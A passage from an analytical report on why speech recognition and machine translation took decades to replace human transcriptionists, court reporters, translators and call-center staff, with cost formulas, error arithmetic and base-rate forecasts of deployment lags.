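| 12 dermatologists | Before and after | 22%, or 20 minutes a day |
| 10,336 emergency visits | Visits with and without the software | 28%, or 73 seconds a visit |
| 3,442 doctors | Users' change against non-users' change | About 12 seconds a visit |

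The simulation is from *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which found no significant reduction in the length of the whole visit. The emergency figures, from *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, would amount to about 24 minutes over a 20-patient shift. The researchers did not assign the software at random, so doctors may have used it more for visits that were easier to document, although the analysis adjusted for how urgent each case was.

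*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reviews the other three studies. In the largest, users of the software went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users in the same organization went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period. Only about 0.2 minutes of the users' 0.5-minute improvement can therefore be credited to the software. A before-and-after study of the 12 dermatologists could not detect such a general trend.

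Randomized trials are the best way to deal with both problems, but there are still few of them. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two among its 27 sources. In a trial at UCLA Health, published in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two commercial programs or to work as usual for two months. One program reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors used the programs for only about a third of visits and reported occasional errors that mattered clinically, most often omissions. A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, in which 66 clinicians began using the software at randomly assigned times, found a larger saving of about half an hour a day.

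Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, announced in August 2024, before these results were available, that it would offer an ambient scribe to doctors at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Human scribes are the workers most exposed to this software. In one program at two emergency departments, cited in the 2026 review, human scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 36%, compared with 28% for software in the other emergency study. The two results come from different hospitals, so they don't show which is better, but software that comes close to a human scribe and costs less is a serious competitor.

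### Court reporters

A court reporter makes the word-for-word record of a trial or deposition, usually on a stenotype, a machine with 22 keys that a trained user presses in combinations to write whole syllables at once. The United States had 17,700 court reporters and live captioners in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* projects the same number for 2034.

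Court reporting has nevertheless shrunk. Dillon's *From court reporting to Web casting* gave 16,260 employees for November 2004 and a forecast of 15% growth over ten years. In 2024 about 26% of court reporters and captioners were self-employed, which leaves about 13,100 employees, roughly a fifth fewer than in 2004. Pohle's *The Job That AI Was Supposed to Kill Needs More Humans* (2026) cites an industry report that found a similar fall of 21% over only ten years, to just under 23,000. The report evidently counts court reporters differently from the bureau.

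By 2006, some court reporters were using speech recognition as a tool. These reporters, called voice writers, repeat everything said in court into a covered microphone, and the software transcribes it. The software only has to recognize one familiar voice at close range, rather than many unfamiliar ones. Voice writers can qualify in about a year, compared with two to four years for stenographers.

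Many states require court reporters to hold a license or certificate. Texas requires candidates to type 225 words a minute for five minutes with 95% accuracy. Certification slows replacement because it determines who may produce the official record, so a court cannot switch to a speech recognizer just because it is cheaper or has a low error rate. Someone has to answer for the transcript, since an appeal may depend on it. Reporters also do work that an error rate does not measure, such as noting gestures and asking a witness to repeat an answer that noise drowned out.

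The same requirements limit the number of new reporters, and many experienced ones are retiring. In California, nearly half of the active licenses are at least 30 years old. State law bars electronic recording in many civil cases, and about 72% of those cases had no word-for-word record between April 2023 and June 2025. The state's Supreme Court heard arguments in June 2026 on whether to allow recording.

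A shortage of stenographers speeds up their replacement because a machine transcript then only has to be better than no record, rather than about as good as a stenographer's. Euratom's scientists likewise preferred a rough translation to none. Courts also meet less resistance when they fill a vacancy with a machine than when they dismiss someone.

North Dakota went furthest, phasing out stenographers in 2026 and recording all proceedings, partly because of the shortage and partly because of cost. A stenographer's transcript could cost a participant hundreds of dollars, while a recording costs $10. The stenographers' replacement is mainly an audio recorder, which courts could have bought decades earlier. Other courts allow "digital" reporters, who train for a few weeks to run the recording equipment and certify the transcripts. So courts can relax their rules about stenography and still have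 a person certify the record.

### Voice agents in call centers

Telephone companies and banks had used speech recognition to avoid hiring operators since the 1980s, but callers could use only a small vocabulary. Voice agents, which companies began to adopt in 2024, combine speech recognition with a language model and a synthetic voice, so callers can explain a problem in their own words. In October 2024 OpenAI began selling developers access to a model that answers speech directly with speech, which shortens the pause before each reply.

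Customer service by text changed first. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost, at the expense of quality, and it began recruiting people again but kept the assistant. Salesforce reported a larger and more lasting cut. Its chief executive said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells customer service software, so he had a product to promote, but he was describing his own company's headcount.

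The clearest reversal was at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced telephone calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologized and let the staff stay.

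The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterward, 2,000 calls a week take about 330 hours, or nine or ten full-time jobs at 35 hours a week. Calls would have had to average 47 minutes to account for 45 jobs.

It is too early to measure the effect on employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and projected a 5% decline over ten years. Many of them work in shops and offices rather than call centers, and the bureau's forecasts for transcriptionists are a reason to treat this projection with caution. The count for court reporters in the table below also includes live captioners.

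| Occupation | Speech technology first sold for the work | Work visibly changed | US employment now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionists | By 2001, to draft reports | 2001 to 2007, from typing to correcting; hospital jobs fell sharply after 2011 | 42,000 (2025) |
| Court reporters | By 2006, for voice writers | 2026, when North Dakota stopped using stenographers | 17,700 (2024) |
| Call-center staff | 1981, for telephone banking in Japan; 2024 for voice agents built on language models | 2024 to 2025, with the first announced cuts and reversals | About 2.8 million customer service representatives (2024) |

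## What caused the delays

By 2001, hospitals could buy software that drafted medical reports, but they cut transcription jobs fastest after 2011. Delays like this one came partly from the software's errors and the work of finding them, and partly from wages, laws and the way people had organized their work.

### Errors that multiply

If a system does a task in n steps, and each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

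P = pⁿ

This assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Rabiner used similar reasoning in 1997 to warn companies against taking credit card numbers by voice too early. A card number has 16 digits, so a recognizer that gets 0.5% of digits wrong gets the whole number right 0.995¹⁶ = 92.3% of the time and wrong 7.7% of the time. Rabiner rounded this failure rate up to 10% or more. He called building such a service before the digit error rate fell below 0.5% "a formula for failure", because even customers who spoke clearly would find it frustrating.

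A company that will accept one misrecognized 16-digit card number in 100 needs a per-digit accuracy p such that p¹⁶ = 0.99, so p = 0.99^(1/16) = 0.99937. That allows errors in 0.063% of digits, or about one in 1,600, which is one-eighth of the error rate Rabiner's threshold allows.

| Digits the recognizer gets wrong | Seven-digit telephone numbers spoiled | 16-digit card numbers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
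| 5% | 30% | 56% |
| 2% | 13% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 7.7% |
| 0.063% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The chance of an error grows with each word a caller has to say, which helps explain why the early telephone services asked for so few. AT&T's recognizer in Spain identified a single word spoken alone 98% of the time, according to Wilpon. Callers chose a topic with two words, so about 96% of them would have reached the one they wanted. If they had needed 16 words at the same accuracy, only 72% would have succeeded.

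Real recognition errors are not independent. NYNEX, the telephone company that ran the New England service asking callers which out-of-service number they had dialed, kept recordings of some responses. *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions* (Yashchin and Ortel, 1991) reports that 881 of these contained nothing but a continuous string of digits. The recognizer got 85% of the digits and 49% of the full strings right. If every string had seven digits and errors were independent, it would have got only 32% of the strings right (0.85⁷). Shorter strings would raise that figure, but they would have to average between four and five digits to explain the whole difference, which is unlikely for telephone numbers.

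The errors therefore cluster, probably because some callers had a bad line or an unusual accent. Suppose the recognizer gets 99% of digits right on the clear half of the calls and 71% on the poor half. The average is 85%, as in NYNEX's data. The recognizer would then get 93% of complete numbers right on the clear calls and 9% on the poor ones, an average of 51%, close to the 49% NYNEX measured.

An average error rate can make a system look less useful than it is. In this example, the recognizer could handle nearly half of the calls on its own if it could identify which calls were clear.

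### The cost of checking

When a system can't finish the work alone, someone has to correct its draft. Let H be the cost per word of doing the job entirely with people, M the cost of preparing the text and running the machine, and C the cost of correcting and finishing the draft. The machine saves money only if

M + C < H

C never falls to zero, because a person who is responsible for the text has to read even a flawless draft. If K is the cost of reading and finishing one word, E the share of words that need fixing and F the cost of fixing one, then C = K + E × F, and the condition becomes

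M + K + E × F < H

A better machine lowers E. It does nothing about K, so there is a limit to what accuracy alone can save.

Isabelle and Bourbeau's cost figures from the 1980 test of TAUM-AVIATION put M at 9.3 Canadian cents a word, C at 9.0 cents and H at 14.5 cents. The machine route therefore cost 18.3 cents a word, 3.8 cents more than human translation.

Revising a human translator's draft cost 3.0 cents a word in the same test, and typing and proofreading the machine's version cost 2.2 cents. If the machine's drafts had been as good as the translators', the total would have been 9.3 + 3.0 + 2.2 = 14.5 cents, the same as using people. If computing had been free and the drafts no better, the total would have been 10.4 cents, 28% less than using people.

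In other trials, the drafts themselves were the problem. In 1985 Canada's Translation Bureau tested Weidner's commercial program MicroCat with six translators who were keen to take part. The vendor trained them for a week and helped choose simple, repetitive texts. After about ten weeks, four of the six were consistently beating their managers' figures for their normal output, which looked like the gain vendors advertised.

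*Evaluating Commercial MT Systems* (Macklovitch, 1991) explains why the evaluators doubted it. In their own offices, the translators also revised colleagues' work and attended meetings. The trial had given them a word processor as well as a translation program, so the evaluators had them translate 24 texts with the word processor alone.

| Steps counted on the machine's side | Result |
|---|---|
| All of them | People alone were nearly twice as fast |
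| Leaving out the machine's running time and later dictionary updates | Machine route 27% slower |
| Also leaving out typing in the original | Machine route 5% slower |

The machine route took nearly twice as long as translating from scratch. Correcting the output took more than 45% of that time, so correction alone took almost as long as translating from scratch. None of the six wanted to keep using the program for the same texts.

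Early speech recognition in hospitals often failed to save time. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* includes one randomized trial, published in 2003, of 2,354 reports. In endocrinology, staff who edited the software's drafts were 87% as productive as staff who typed reports in the ordinary way. In psychiatry, transcriptionists were 63% as productive and secretaries 56%. A later review, *Technological progress in electronic health record system optimization*, counts five studies in which speech recognition shortened documentation time, nine in which it lengthened it, and four that found no difference.

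The software also gave hospitals faster reports, a reason to buy it that the cost formula leaves out. At one American military hospital, the average wait for a radiology report fell from 15.7 hours to 4.7. In an emergency department, the wait for a finished chart fell from about 40 minutes to under four. A doctor with a patient waiting might reasonably pay for that speed even if the labor cost more.

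### Inputs that the tests left out

Of the 1,636 responses NYNEX collected, 881 (54%) were strings of digits, 14% contained extra speech, and in 32% the caller said nothing. Even a recognizer that never got a digit wrong would have had nothing to use in about a third of the responses, and would have needed a way to ignore the extra words in others.

Builders tend to leave such cases out because they test only the task they want to measure. Someone measuring digit recognition collects recordings of digits, which leaves out callers who cough, talk to a child or stay silent, even though the service has to handle every call.

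AT&T's trials in 1986 and 1987 seemed promising, but its recognizer could not handle extra words until the company developed wordspotting in 1990. This delayed AT&T by several years, and the successful field trials came in 1991 and 1992.

TAUM-AVIATION's developers had a similar problem when they moved from hydraulics to electronics. In health care, the gap between tests and ordinary use remains. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, a 2026 study of German nursing homes, notes that most evaluations of speech documentation took place in controlled settings, so their results may not carry over to routine care.

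### Not knowing which answers are wrong

Wilpon points out that for a long time researchers scored a recognizer as either right or wrong, ignoring the possibility that it could make no decision. This ability to reject speech was hard to build. A recognizer could often detect that two of its words fitted a sound about equally well, but it was much worse at detecting that the caller had said something on a different subject.

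NYNEX's service shows what rejection can do. It accepted a number only if the number had seven digits, began with a valid three-digit exchange code and scored above a set level of confidence. In the collection, 282 responses passed. If they all came from the 881 clean ones, the rules had this effect:

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the system would act on | 881 | 282 |
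| Right | 432 | 258 |
| Wrong | 449 | 24 |
| Share right | 49% | 91.5% |

The rules removed about 95% of the wrong numbers and about 40% of the right ones. The remaining errors were close to independent, as one would expect if the rules had removed most of the calls on poor lines. The recognizer got 98.5% of the digits right in the accepted numbers, which would make 90% of those numbers entirely right if the errors were independent.

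The drawback was that the system would have acted on only 17% of all responses, and the rest would have needed a second try, a keypad or an operator. NYNEX could accept this low automation rate because an operator was already there.

Without a signal like NYNEX's confidence score, someone has to check all the output, as Bar-Hillel warned in 1960. Suppose a hospital translates 1,000 passages, and ten contain a dangerous mistake. If the software flags 50 passages that include all ten, a translator reads 50. If it flags none or the wrong ones, she has to read all 1,000, so K in the cost formula applies to every word.

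Dictation programs and web translators have usually produced an answer whatever the input. Awkward wording used to help readers spot errors, but they lost that clue as the output became more fluent. An American rule makes up for this lack of warning by requiring a human to review every critical health translation. This helps explain why translation without a human check arrived decades earlier for web pages than for medical instructions.

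### Cheap people and small jobs

Cheap human labor also delays the adoption of machines. ALPAC found that the government's part-time translators were cheaper and quicker than the Air Force's computer operation, and hospitals could later send dictation to typists in India. In each case the machine had to beat the cheapest competent person available, rather than one paid the average rate.

The fixed cost of setting up a system matters as much as the wage. *Brookings' The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A computer vision system that did all the checking would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. An industrial bakery with hundreds of bakers might save enough. The point at which the two costs are equal is the minimum viable scale:

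minimum scale = fixed cost / saving per unit of work

Adding another 10,000 terms to TAUM-AVIATION's dictionary would have cost about $490,000. Even if computing had been free, the system would have saved only 4.1 cents a word, so the Translation Bureau would have had to translate about 12 million words with it to recover the cost of the terms alone. In its survey, the Bureau had found less than half that volume of suitable manuals a year.

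According to the model behind the Brookings article, only 23% of the pay for tasks that computer vision could do in the American economy is worth replacing at the cost of a custom-built system, because most workers are at firms too small to spread that cost. If one supplier served a whole industry at competitive prices, the share would rise to as much as 88%. These estimates come from around 2023 and assume expensive customization, so a general model that needs little of it would make more tasks worth automating. The effect of spreading costs still fits Google's history, since Google could spread the cost of a translation system over hundreds of millions of users, while TAUM had one customer.

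Machines are easier to deploy when nobody is already doing the work. Wilpon separates services that cut a company's costs from services that bring in new revenue. Customers of a cost-cutting service used to talk to a person, and the company keeps most of the savings, so these customers have little patience with mistakes. Customers of a new service gain something they did not have before. This is one reason Japanese bank customers could check their balances by voice 11 years before AT&T announced that it would automate its operators' calls.

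### Missing data and slow computers

Until about 1990, adding a word to a telephone recognizer meant recording many people saying it, which was practical for ten digits but not for a directory of names. Engineers then built models of the sounds within words, which they could combine to recognize any word whose pronunciation they knew. In mid-1992 Bell-Northern Research opened an experimental line on which callers could get a share price by saying any of 2,000 company names, and the line soon received thousands of calls a day.

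Statistical methods brought a similar change to translation, but only for languages with plenty of parallel text. That probably explains part of the difference between the machine's Spanish and Somali translations in the Seattle hospital, although differences between the languages themselves may matter too.

Slow, expensive computing held back several speech recognition systems whose methods already worked. IBM's 1,000-word program took an hour to decode a sentence, and Harpy cost $5 a sentence. Speech recognition once ran only on special circuit boards with their own signal-processing chips, but by 1997, according to Rabiner, good recognizers came as cheap software for an ordinary PC.

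Delays caused by slow hardware were easier to forecast than the others. Because computers were improving at a fairly steady rate, the Bakers correctly estimated in 1993 roughly when desktop machines would be fast enough for continuous dictation. There was no comparable trend for predicting when a legislature would change a statute.

### Who answers for a mistake

Laws and professional rules can keep a machine out of use even after it is good enough, as certification does in court reporting. NCRA, the American court reporters' association, describes stenographers as impartial officers of the court who must comply with state laws and court rules.

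The clearest test of such rules was an experiment Congress ordered in 1982 on whether ordinary tape recorders could replace stenographers in federal trial courts, where the law then allowed only "shorthand or mechanical means". *A Comparative Evaluation of Stenographic and Audiotape Methods* (Greenwood, Horney and colleagues, 1983) compared the two methods side by side in 12 courtrooms. A stenographer made the official record, while a clerk ran a recorder and sent the tapes to a typing company whenever someone ordered a transcript.

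The researchers compared matching pages from 82 cases and played the tape wherever the two versions differed.

| Measure | Tape recorder and typist | Stenographer |
|---|---|---|
| Version that matched the tape, all differences | 56% | 36% |
| Version that matched the tape, differences likely to matter in court | 62% | 38% |
| Ordinary transcripts filed within 30 days | 83% | 64% |
| Average cost to the government per year | $18,604 | $40,514 |

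Panels of judges and lawyers picked out the 744 differences in the second row. For that row, the researchers gave the stenographer the benefit of the doubt whenever the tape was unclear. The test still favored tape, because the typists had worked from the same recordings used to settle each disagreement. If a stenographer correctly heard a word that the microphone missed, it could be credited only as a doubtful case. The filing figures may also understate the stenographers' speed, since they could deliver a transcript to the parties before filing it. Neither problem is large enough to explain the cost difference.

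California law still bars audio recording of hearings in most civil cases, although federal courts and many other states now commonly record theirs. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, the state's chief justice, Guerrero (2026), wrote that making an audio record had been possible and fairly simple "for many decades". In 2023 the Los Angeles court alone held more than 332,000 hearings without a word-for-word record. By 2024, according to its executive officer, all or nearly all of its courtrooms had recording equipment.

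The California Supreme Court ruled on 10 August 2026 that courts must make an exception to the ban on recording most civil cases where litigants can't afford a private reporter and would otherwise have no record. Sabalow (2026), in *No court reporter?*, described the decision as a blow to court reporters' unions. By November the Los Angeles courts were letting these litigants request an official recording, as Dangelantonio (2026) reported in *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings*. The ban still applies to litigants who can afford a private reporter.

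In reply to the 1983 results, Lykken lists states that tried recording and went back to stenographers, at least in part. The list appeared in a magazine for court reporters, which has an interest in the outcome. Texas brought stenographers back in 2001 after trying audio and video, citing the advantage of immediate transcripts. Lykken also argues that recording equipment needs constant maintenance and that courts pay more for worse transcripts. In the federal test, however, typists could deliver transcripts overnight and even within two hours. Still, a return to stenographers after a real trial is evidence that some courts found problems that a supervised experiment had missed.

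### Fitting the machine into the work

A machine that does one step well may save little time until people change the steps around it. In the Weidner trial, translators had to type in the original, mark the parts that should not be translated, and find missing words and add them to a dictionary before the program could start. Most of the texts were under 1,500 words, so a translator working without the program could be well into the translation by then.

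Deployment sometimes depends on another organization. In 1993 AT&T tested a service that would dial a number for a caller who had just asked directory assistance for it. AT&T had no electronic access to the local telephone companies' directories, so it used speech recognition to get the number as the local company's computer read it aloud. A data connection would have been simpler and more accurate, but AT&T and the local company would have had to agree on one.

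In hospitals, the delay depended on where the finished note went, which changed only with electronic records. A department could buy speech software with one decision, but moving every ward to electronic records took most of a decade and federal money.

### Was most of the delay technical?

One way to separate the causes is to divide each lag at the system's first successful field test, meaning a trial on ordinary inputs in which it did about as well as people, or well enough for its operator to go ahead. The causes of delay were mostly technical before that test and mostly organizational after it.

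| Task and end point | Start | Passed a field test | End point reached | Years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's weather bulletins, national service | 1954 | 1977 | 1978 | 23 | 1 |
| AT&T operator calls, national service | 1952 | 1992 | 1994 | 40 | 2 |
| Neural translation, general web service | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | 2 | Under 1 |
| Medical dictation, rapid fall in hospital jobs | 1952 | 2003 to 2007 | 2011 | 51 to 55 | 4 to 8 |
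| Spanish discharge instructions with no human check | 1954 | 2025 | Not by July 2026 | 71 | More than 1 |
| Audio recording in most California civil cases | Not comparable | 1983 | Not by November 2026 | Not comparable | More than 43 |

The date for medical use is the least certain. The randomized trial published in 2003 found that the software slowed typists down, and by 2007 an executive who sold it claimed large gains, so it probably became worthwhile for many hospitals between those years.

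In the four cases that reached their end point, more than 90% of the years came before the field test. That figure counts from the 1950s, when nobody was trying to automate collect calls or weather bulletins. The share falls to between 69% and 80% when counted from the first project or product aimed at the task (1975 for the bulletins, 1985 for AT&T and 1990 for dictation). On either count, most of the delay before these systems came into use was technical.

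Both counts probably overstate how much of the delay was technical. Some of the early delay occurred because sponsors stopped funding research, as American agencies did for translation after the mid-1960s and ARPA did for speech after 1976. Operators also tend to run field tests when they are already prepared to buy. Canada's weather service had a legal duty to publish in French and trouble keeping translators, and AT&T owned both the recognizer and the telephone network. Their short waits after the test may not be typical of organizations without such reasons to hurry.

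The strongest evidence for organizational delay comes from medical transcription and the courts. By 2016, hospitals had been cutting transcription jobs for years as electronic records spread, even though the software's drafts still had many times more errors than the versions transcriptionists had corrected. If accuracy had been the main obstacle, those jobs should have lasted until the drafts came close to the quality of a transcriptionist's work. The technical explanation fits the years before about 2007 much better, when editing a draft could take longer than typing.

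Court recorders had little left to improve after 1983, so waiting for better technology can't explain the 43 years since then. California is an extreme case, though, and a law protected the incumbents there. The federal courts and many states moved sooner with the same equipment. This suggests that organizational delay varies far more between places than technical delay does, because a better recognizer is soon available everywhere, while each court system has to change its own rules.

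## Turning the record into base rates

A forecaster can combine the lags in speech recognition and machine translation into a yearly rate and use it to estimate the chance that something not yet done will be done by a given date. The arithmetic is simple, but the choices behind it can change the answer more than fourfold.

### Ten lags

| Case | Start point | End point | Years | End point reached? |
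|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | Bell Labs machine, 1952 | Telephone banking in Japan, 1981 | 29 | Yes |
| Translation that normally needs no revision | Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 1954 | METEO in service, 1977 | 23 | Yes |
| METEO as a project | Contract, 1975 | METEO in service, 1977 | 2 | Yes |
| AT&T operator calls as a project | First study, 1985 | National service, 1994 | 9 | Yes |
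| Continuous dictation | IBM's 1,000-word program, 1979 | NaturallySpeaking on sale, 1997 | 18 | Yes |
| Statistical translation | IBM's first results, 1990 | Google's web service, 2006 | 16 | Yes |
| Neural translation | First strong results, 2014 | Google's web service, 2016 | 2 | Yes |
| Aircraft manuals as a project | TAUM-AVIATION contract, 1976 | Routine service | 5 | No, abandoned in 1981 |
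| General translation without review | Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 1954 | Reliance on any text, unchecked | 72 so far | Not by 2026 |
| General transcription without review | Bell Labs machine, 1952 | Reliance on any recording, unchecked | 74 so far | Not by 2026 |

In the last two rows, reliance means that organizations routinely publish or act on the output without anyone checking it, even where a mistake would do harm. Free web translation does not meet that standard, because most of its users only want the gist.

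Other reasonable choices would change several rows. For example, Euratom scientists began reading raw machine translations of Russian texts in 1964, and using that as the end point in the second row instead of METEO would cut the lag from 23 years to ten.

### Why unfinished cases belong in the estimate

The seven finished lags add up to 99 years, an average of 14. The three censored cases add another 151 years of waiting. Leaving them out would make deployment look faster than it was, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

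The usual remedy is to count years at risk, meaning years in which the end point could have occurred but had not yet done so:

yearly rate = end points reached / years at risk

Without the unfinished cases, the rate is 7/99, or 7.1% a year. With them, it is 7/250, or 2.8%. If the rate stays constant, the chance of reaching an end point within m years is 1 − e^(−rate × m). Over ten years, the chance is 51% at the higher rate and 24% at the lower one.

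This method assumes that a project that stopped would have had the same chance of success as the others if it had continued. TAUM-AVIATION adds five years without success and then drops out of the count. The Translation Bureau stopped paying for it because the system looked uneconomic, so its chance was probably lower, which would make the 2.8% slightly too high.

The rate was also far from constant.

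| Years since the start point | End points reached | Years at risk | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 3 | 78 | 3.8% |
| 10 to 30 | 4 | 86 | 4.7% |
| More than 30 | 0 | 86 | 0% |

All the years at risk in the bottom row come from general translation and general transcription without review. The most likely explanation is that these two tasks are much harder than the rest. The other eight cases reached seven end points in 104 years at risk, or 6.7% a year, so the 2.8% averages fairly quick tasks with two that have not reached an end point.

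The start point makes an even larger difference. Three cases start with a project, meaning an organization had committed money to one job. They reached two end points in 16 years at risk, or 12.5% a year. The seven cases that start with a demonstration or a laboratory result reached five end points in 234 years at risk, or 2.1% a year. METEO's launch appears in both groups, so the combined rate counts it twice.

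### One forecast from several start points

General translation without review has not arrived yet, so its observed rate is zero, but it would be absurd to forecast a zero chance of it arriving by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule of succession is an old way around this problem. If an event has occurred in S of T trials, the rule estimates the chance that it will occur in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. Her assistant, who treats each year as a trial, gets 10/21, or 48%.

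Their solution replaces trials with a constant but unknown yearly rate λ. With no events in T years, they add one virtual event, an imaginary success that keeps the estimate above zero. The probability density for the rate is then T × e^(−Tλ). For any given rate, the chance of no event in the next m years is e^(−mλ), and averaging this over all possible rates gives T/(T + m). So

chance of an event in the next m years = m / (T + m)

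General machine translation without human review has not arrived in the 72 years since 1954. The chance that it arrives in the next ten is 10/82, or 12%. If the count starts in 2018, when Microsoft claimed parity with human translators on Chinese news, only 8 years have passed and the chance is 10/18, or 56%.

| Start point | Years without the event | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 1954 | 72 | 12% |
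| IBM's statistical results, 1990 | 36 | 22% |
| Google's statistical service, 2006 | 20 | 33% |
| Neural translation results, 2014 | 12 | 45% |
| Microsoft's parity claim, 2018 | 8 | 56% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 71% |

The chance is higher when the observation period is shorter, because the virtual event counts for more against fewer real years. Someone who starts the clock in 2022, with four years of observation, therefore gets a higher chance than someone with 72. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does poorly when the observation period is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly criticizes the original rule for giving an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first time step.

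### Which start point is defensible?

A forecaster who counts from 1954, the year of the first public demonstration, can't be accused of picking a convenient date. But that program had only 250 dictionary entries, and neither it nor its successors for decades could translate text without review. Those years are weak evidence about a system that learned from billions of words.

2018 is a poor starting date because it comes from an impressive announcement. People are likely to restart the clock whenever a result makes success look close, which keeps T small and the forecast high. Microsoft's claim also covered only one translation direction, one kind of text and single sentences, and critics overturned it within months. The neural results of 2014 are a better starting date because they introduced the method that current systems still build on.

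Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies this kind of reasoning to the arrival of human-level AI. It treats the start time as one of four inputs the forecaster has to justify, along with the chance of success on the first trial, the number of virtual successes, and the definition of a trial. It uses common sense and relevant reference classes to choose these inputs.

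The ten lags can play that part here. Leaving out the case to be forecast, the other nine reached seven end points in 178 years at risk, or one every 25.4 years. A forecaster can therefore spread the virtual event over V = 25.4 years before adding the years observed:

chance of an event in the next m years = m / (V + T + m)

| Start point | Chance without the other cases | Chance with the other cases |
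|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 12% | 9% |
| 2014 | 45% | 21% |
| 2018 | 56% | 23% |

The choice between 2014 and 2018 now hardly matters. A critic could fairly say that the lag for transcription should also be measured from a later date, since the other nine cases still include its 74 years. Measuring it from Microsoft's 2016 claim about telephone calls cuts V to 16.3 years and raises the forecast that starts in 2018 to 29%. A forecast between 20% and 30% is therefore easier to defend than either 12% or 56%.

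Even that range depends on the obstacle being technical. The American rule on health translations would require a reviewer even if the software were perfect. The relevant cases for legal obstacles like this are laws that protected an existing way of working, such as California's ban on audio recording. The quality of a translation in 2018 has no bearing on them.

### How much ten cases can tell a forecaster

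Seven events give only a rough estimate of the yearly rate. Even if the ten cases were independent, a standard 95% interval for a count of seven would run from 1.1% to 5.8% a year, or an 11% to 44% chance over ten years.

The cases are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Slow computers held back both dictation and translation, and American agencies cut funding for both. IBM's speech group showed its translation researchers that probabilities could replace handwritten rules, and neural networks later improved both technologies within a few years of each other. The ten rows probably contain about as much information as five independent cases.

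Selection can also bias the base rates in either direction. Writers on AI return to speech recognition and machine translation partly because the early forecasts failed so badly, so a forecaster who applies their lags to every AI system will probably overestimate the typical lag. But selection can hide slow cases too, because many abandoned projects left no record, let alone a detailed evaluation like TAUM-AVIATION's. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one participant found that even the projects on a list of the best examples of quick and dramatic technical progress took more than 50 years on average to reach a milestone, and the list omitted the many projects that failed.

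One check is to look at machines that read print and handwriting. They also turn messy human input into text, work that people once did by hand. The dates below are the ones that histories of the field usually give.

| Case | Start point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers on checks | Bank of America and the Stanford Research Institute show a check-handling machine, 1955 | The bank puts it into service, 1959 | 4 |
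| Typed addresses on mail | David Shepard shows a machine that reads typed letters, 1951 | The US Post Office installs an address reader in Detroit, 1965 | 14 |
| Handwritten amounts on checks | Bell Labs publishes a neural network that reads handwritten ZIP code digits, 1989 | American banks begin using a reader based on the same approach, 1996 | 7 |

The three successes had an average lag of 8.3 years, compared with 29 for spoken digits and 23 for weather bulletins. All five are narrow deployments, and their median lag is 14 years. Speech and translation therefore seem to be toward the slow end, although three successes picked from memory are also a biased sample.

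Machine reading of account numbers had the shortest lag because banks changed the input. They printed the numbers in magnetic ink, and the industry later settled on characters shaped so that a machine could tell them apart. Callers could not change their voices in the same way, though NTT came close by limiting its customers to 16 words.

Handwriting allowed no such change, so the check reader relied on rejecting checks it could not read reliably. Yann LeCun, who led the Bell Labs work, wrote with colleagues in 1998 that banks considered a reader worth using once it could read half of the checks with fewer than 1% errors. Banks could start by automating only half because they already had staff who typed in the amounts and could handle the rest.

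Address reading has not reached the harder end point either. In the 2020s, more than half a century after the Detroit installation, the US Postal Service still employed people to type in addresses from pictures of envelopes that its machines could not read.

### What AI researchers predicted

A forecaster could also ask experts instead of using the historical cases. Three large surveys of AI researchers have included the same questions about translation, transcription and telephone banking, so a forecaster can compare the researchers' answers with what happened.

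Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences in May and June 2016, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted replied. Each person considered a few of 32 tasks, so only 42 answered on translation, 33 on transcription and 31 on telephone banking. The task descriptions were fairly exact:

- Translation had to be about as good as that of a fluent bilingual with no skill at translating, for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic.
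- Transcription had to match a typical person on varied accents in a noisy place.
- Telephone banking had to be as good as human operators provide, including one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card, without annoying customers more than people do.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. The 2023 response rate was 15%, and each task received about 250 estimates, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

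| Task | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2022 survey | Reached by February 2023? | Reached by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
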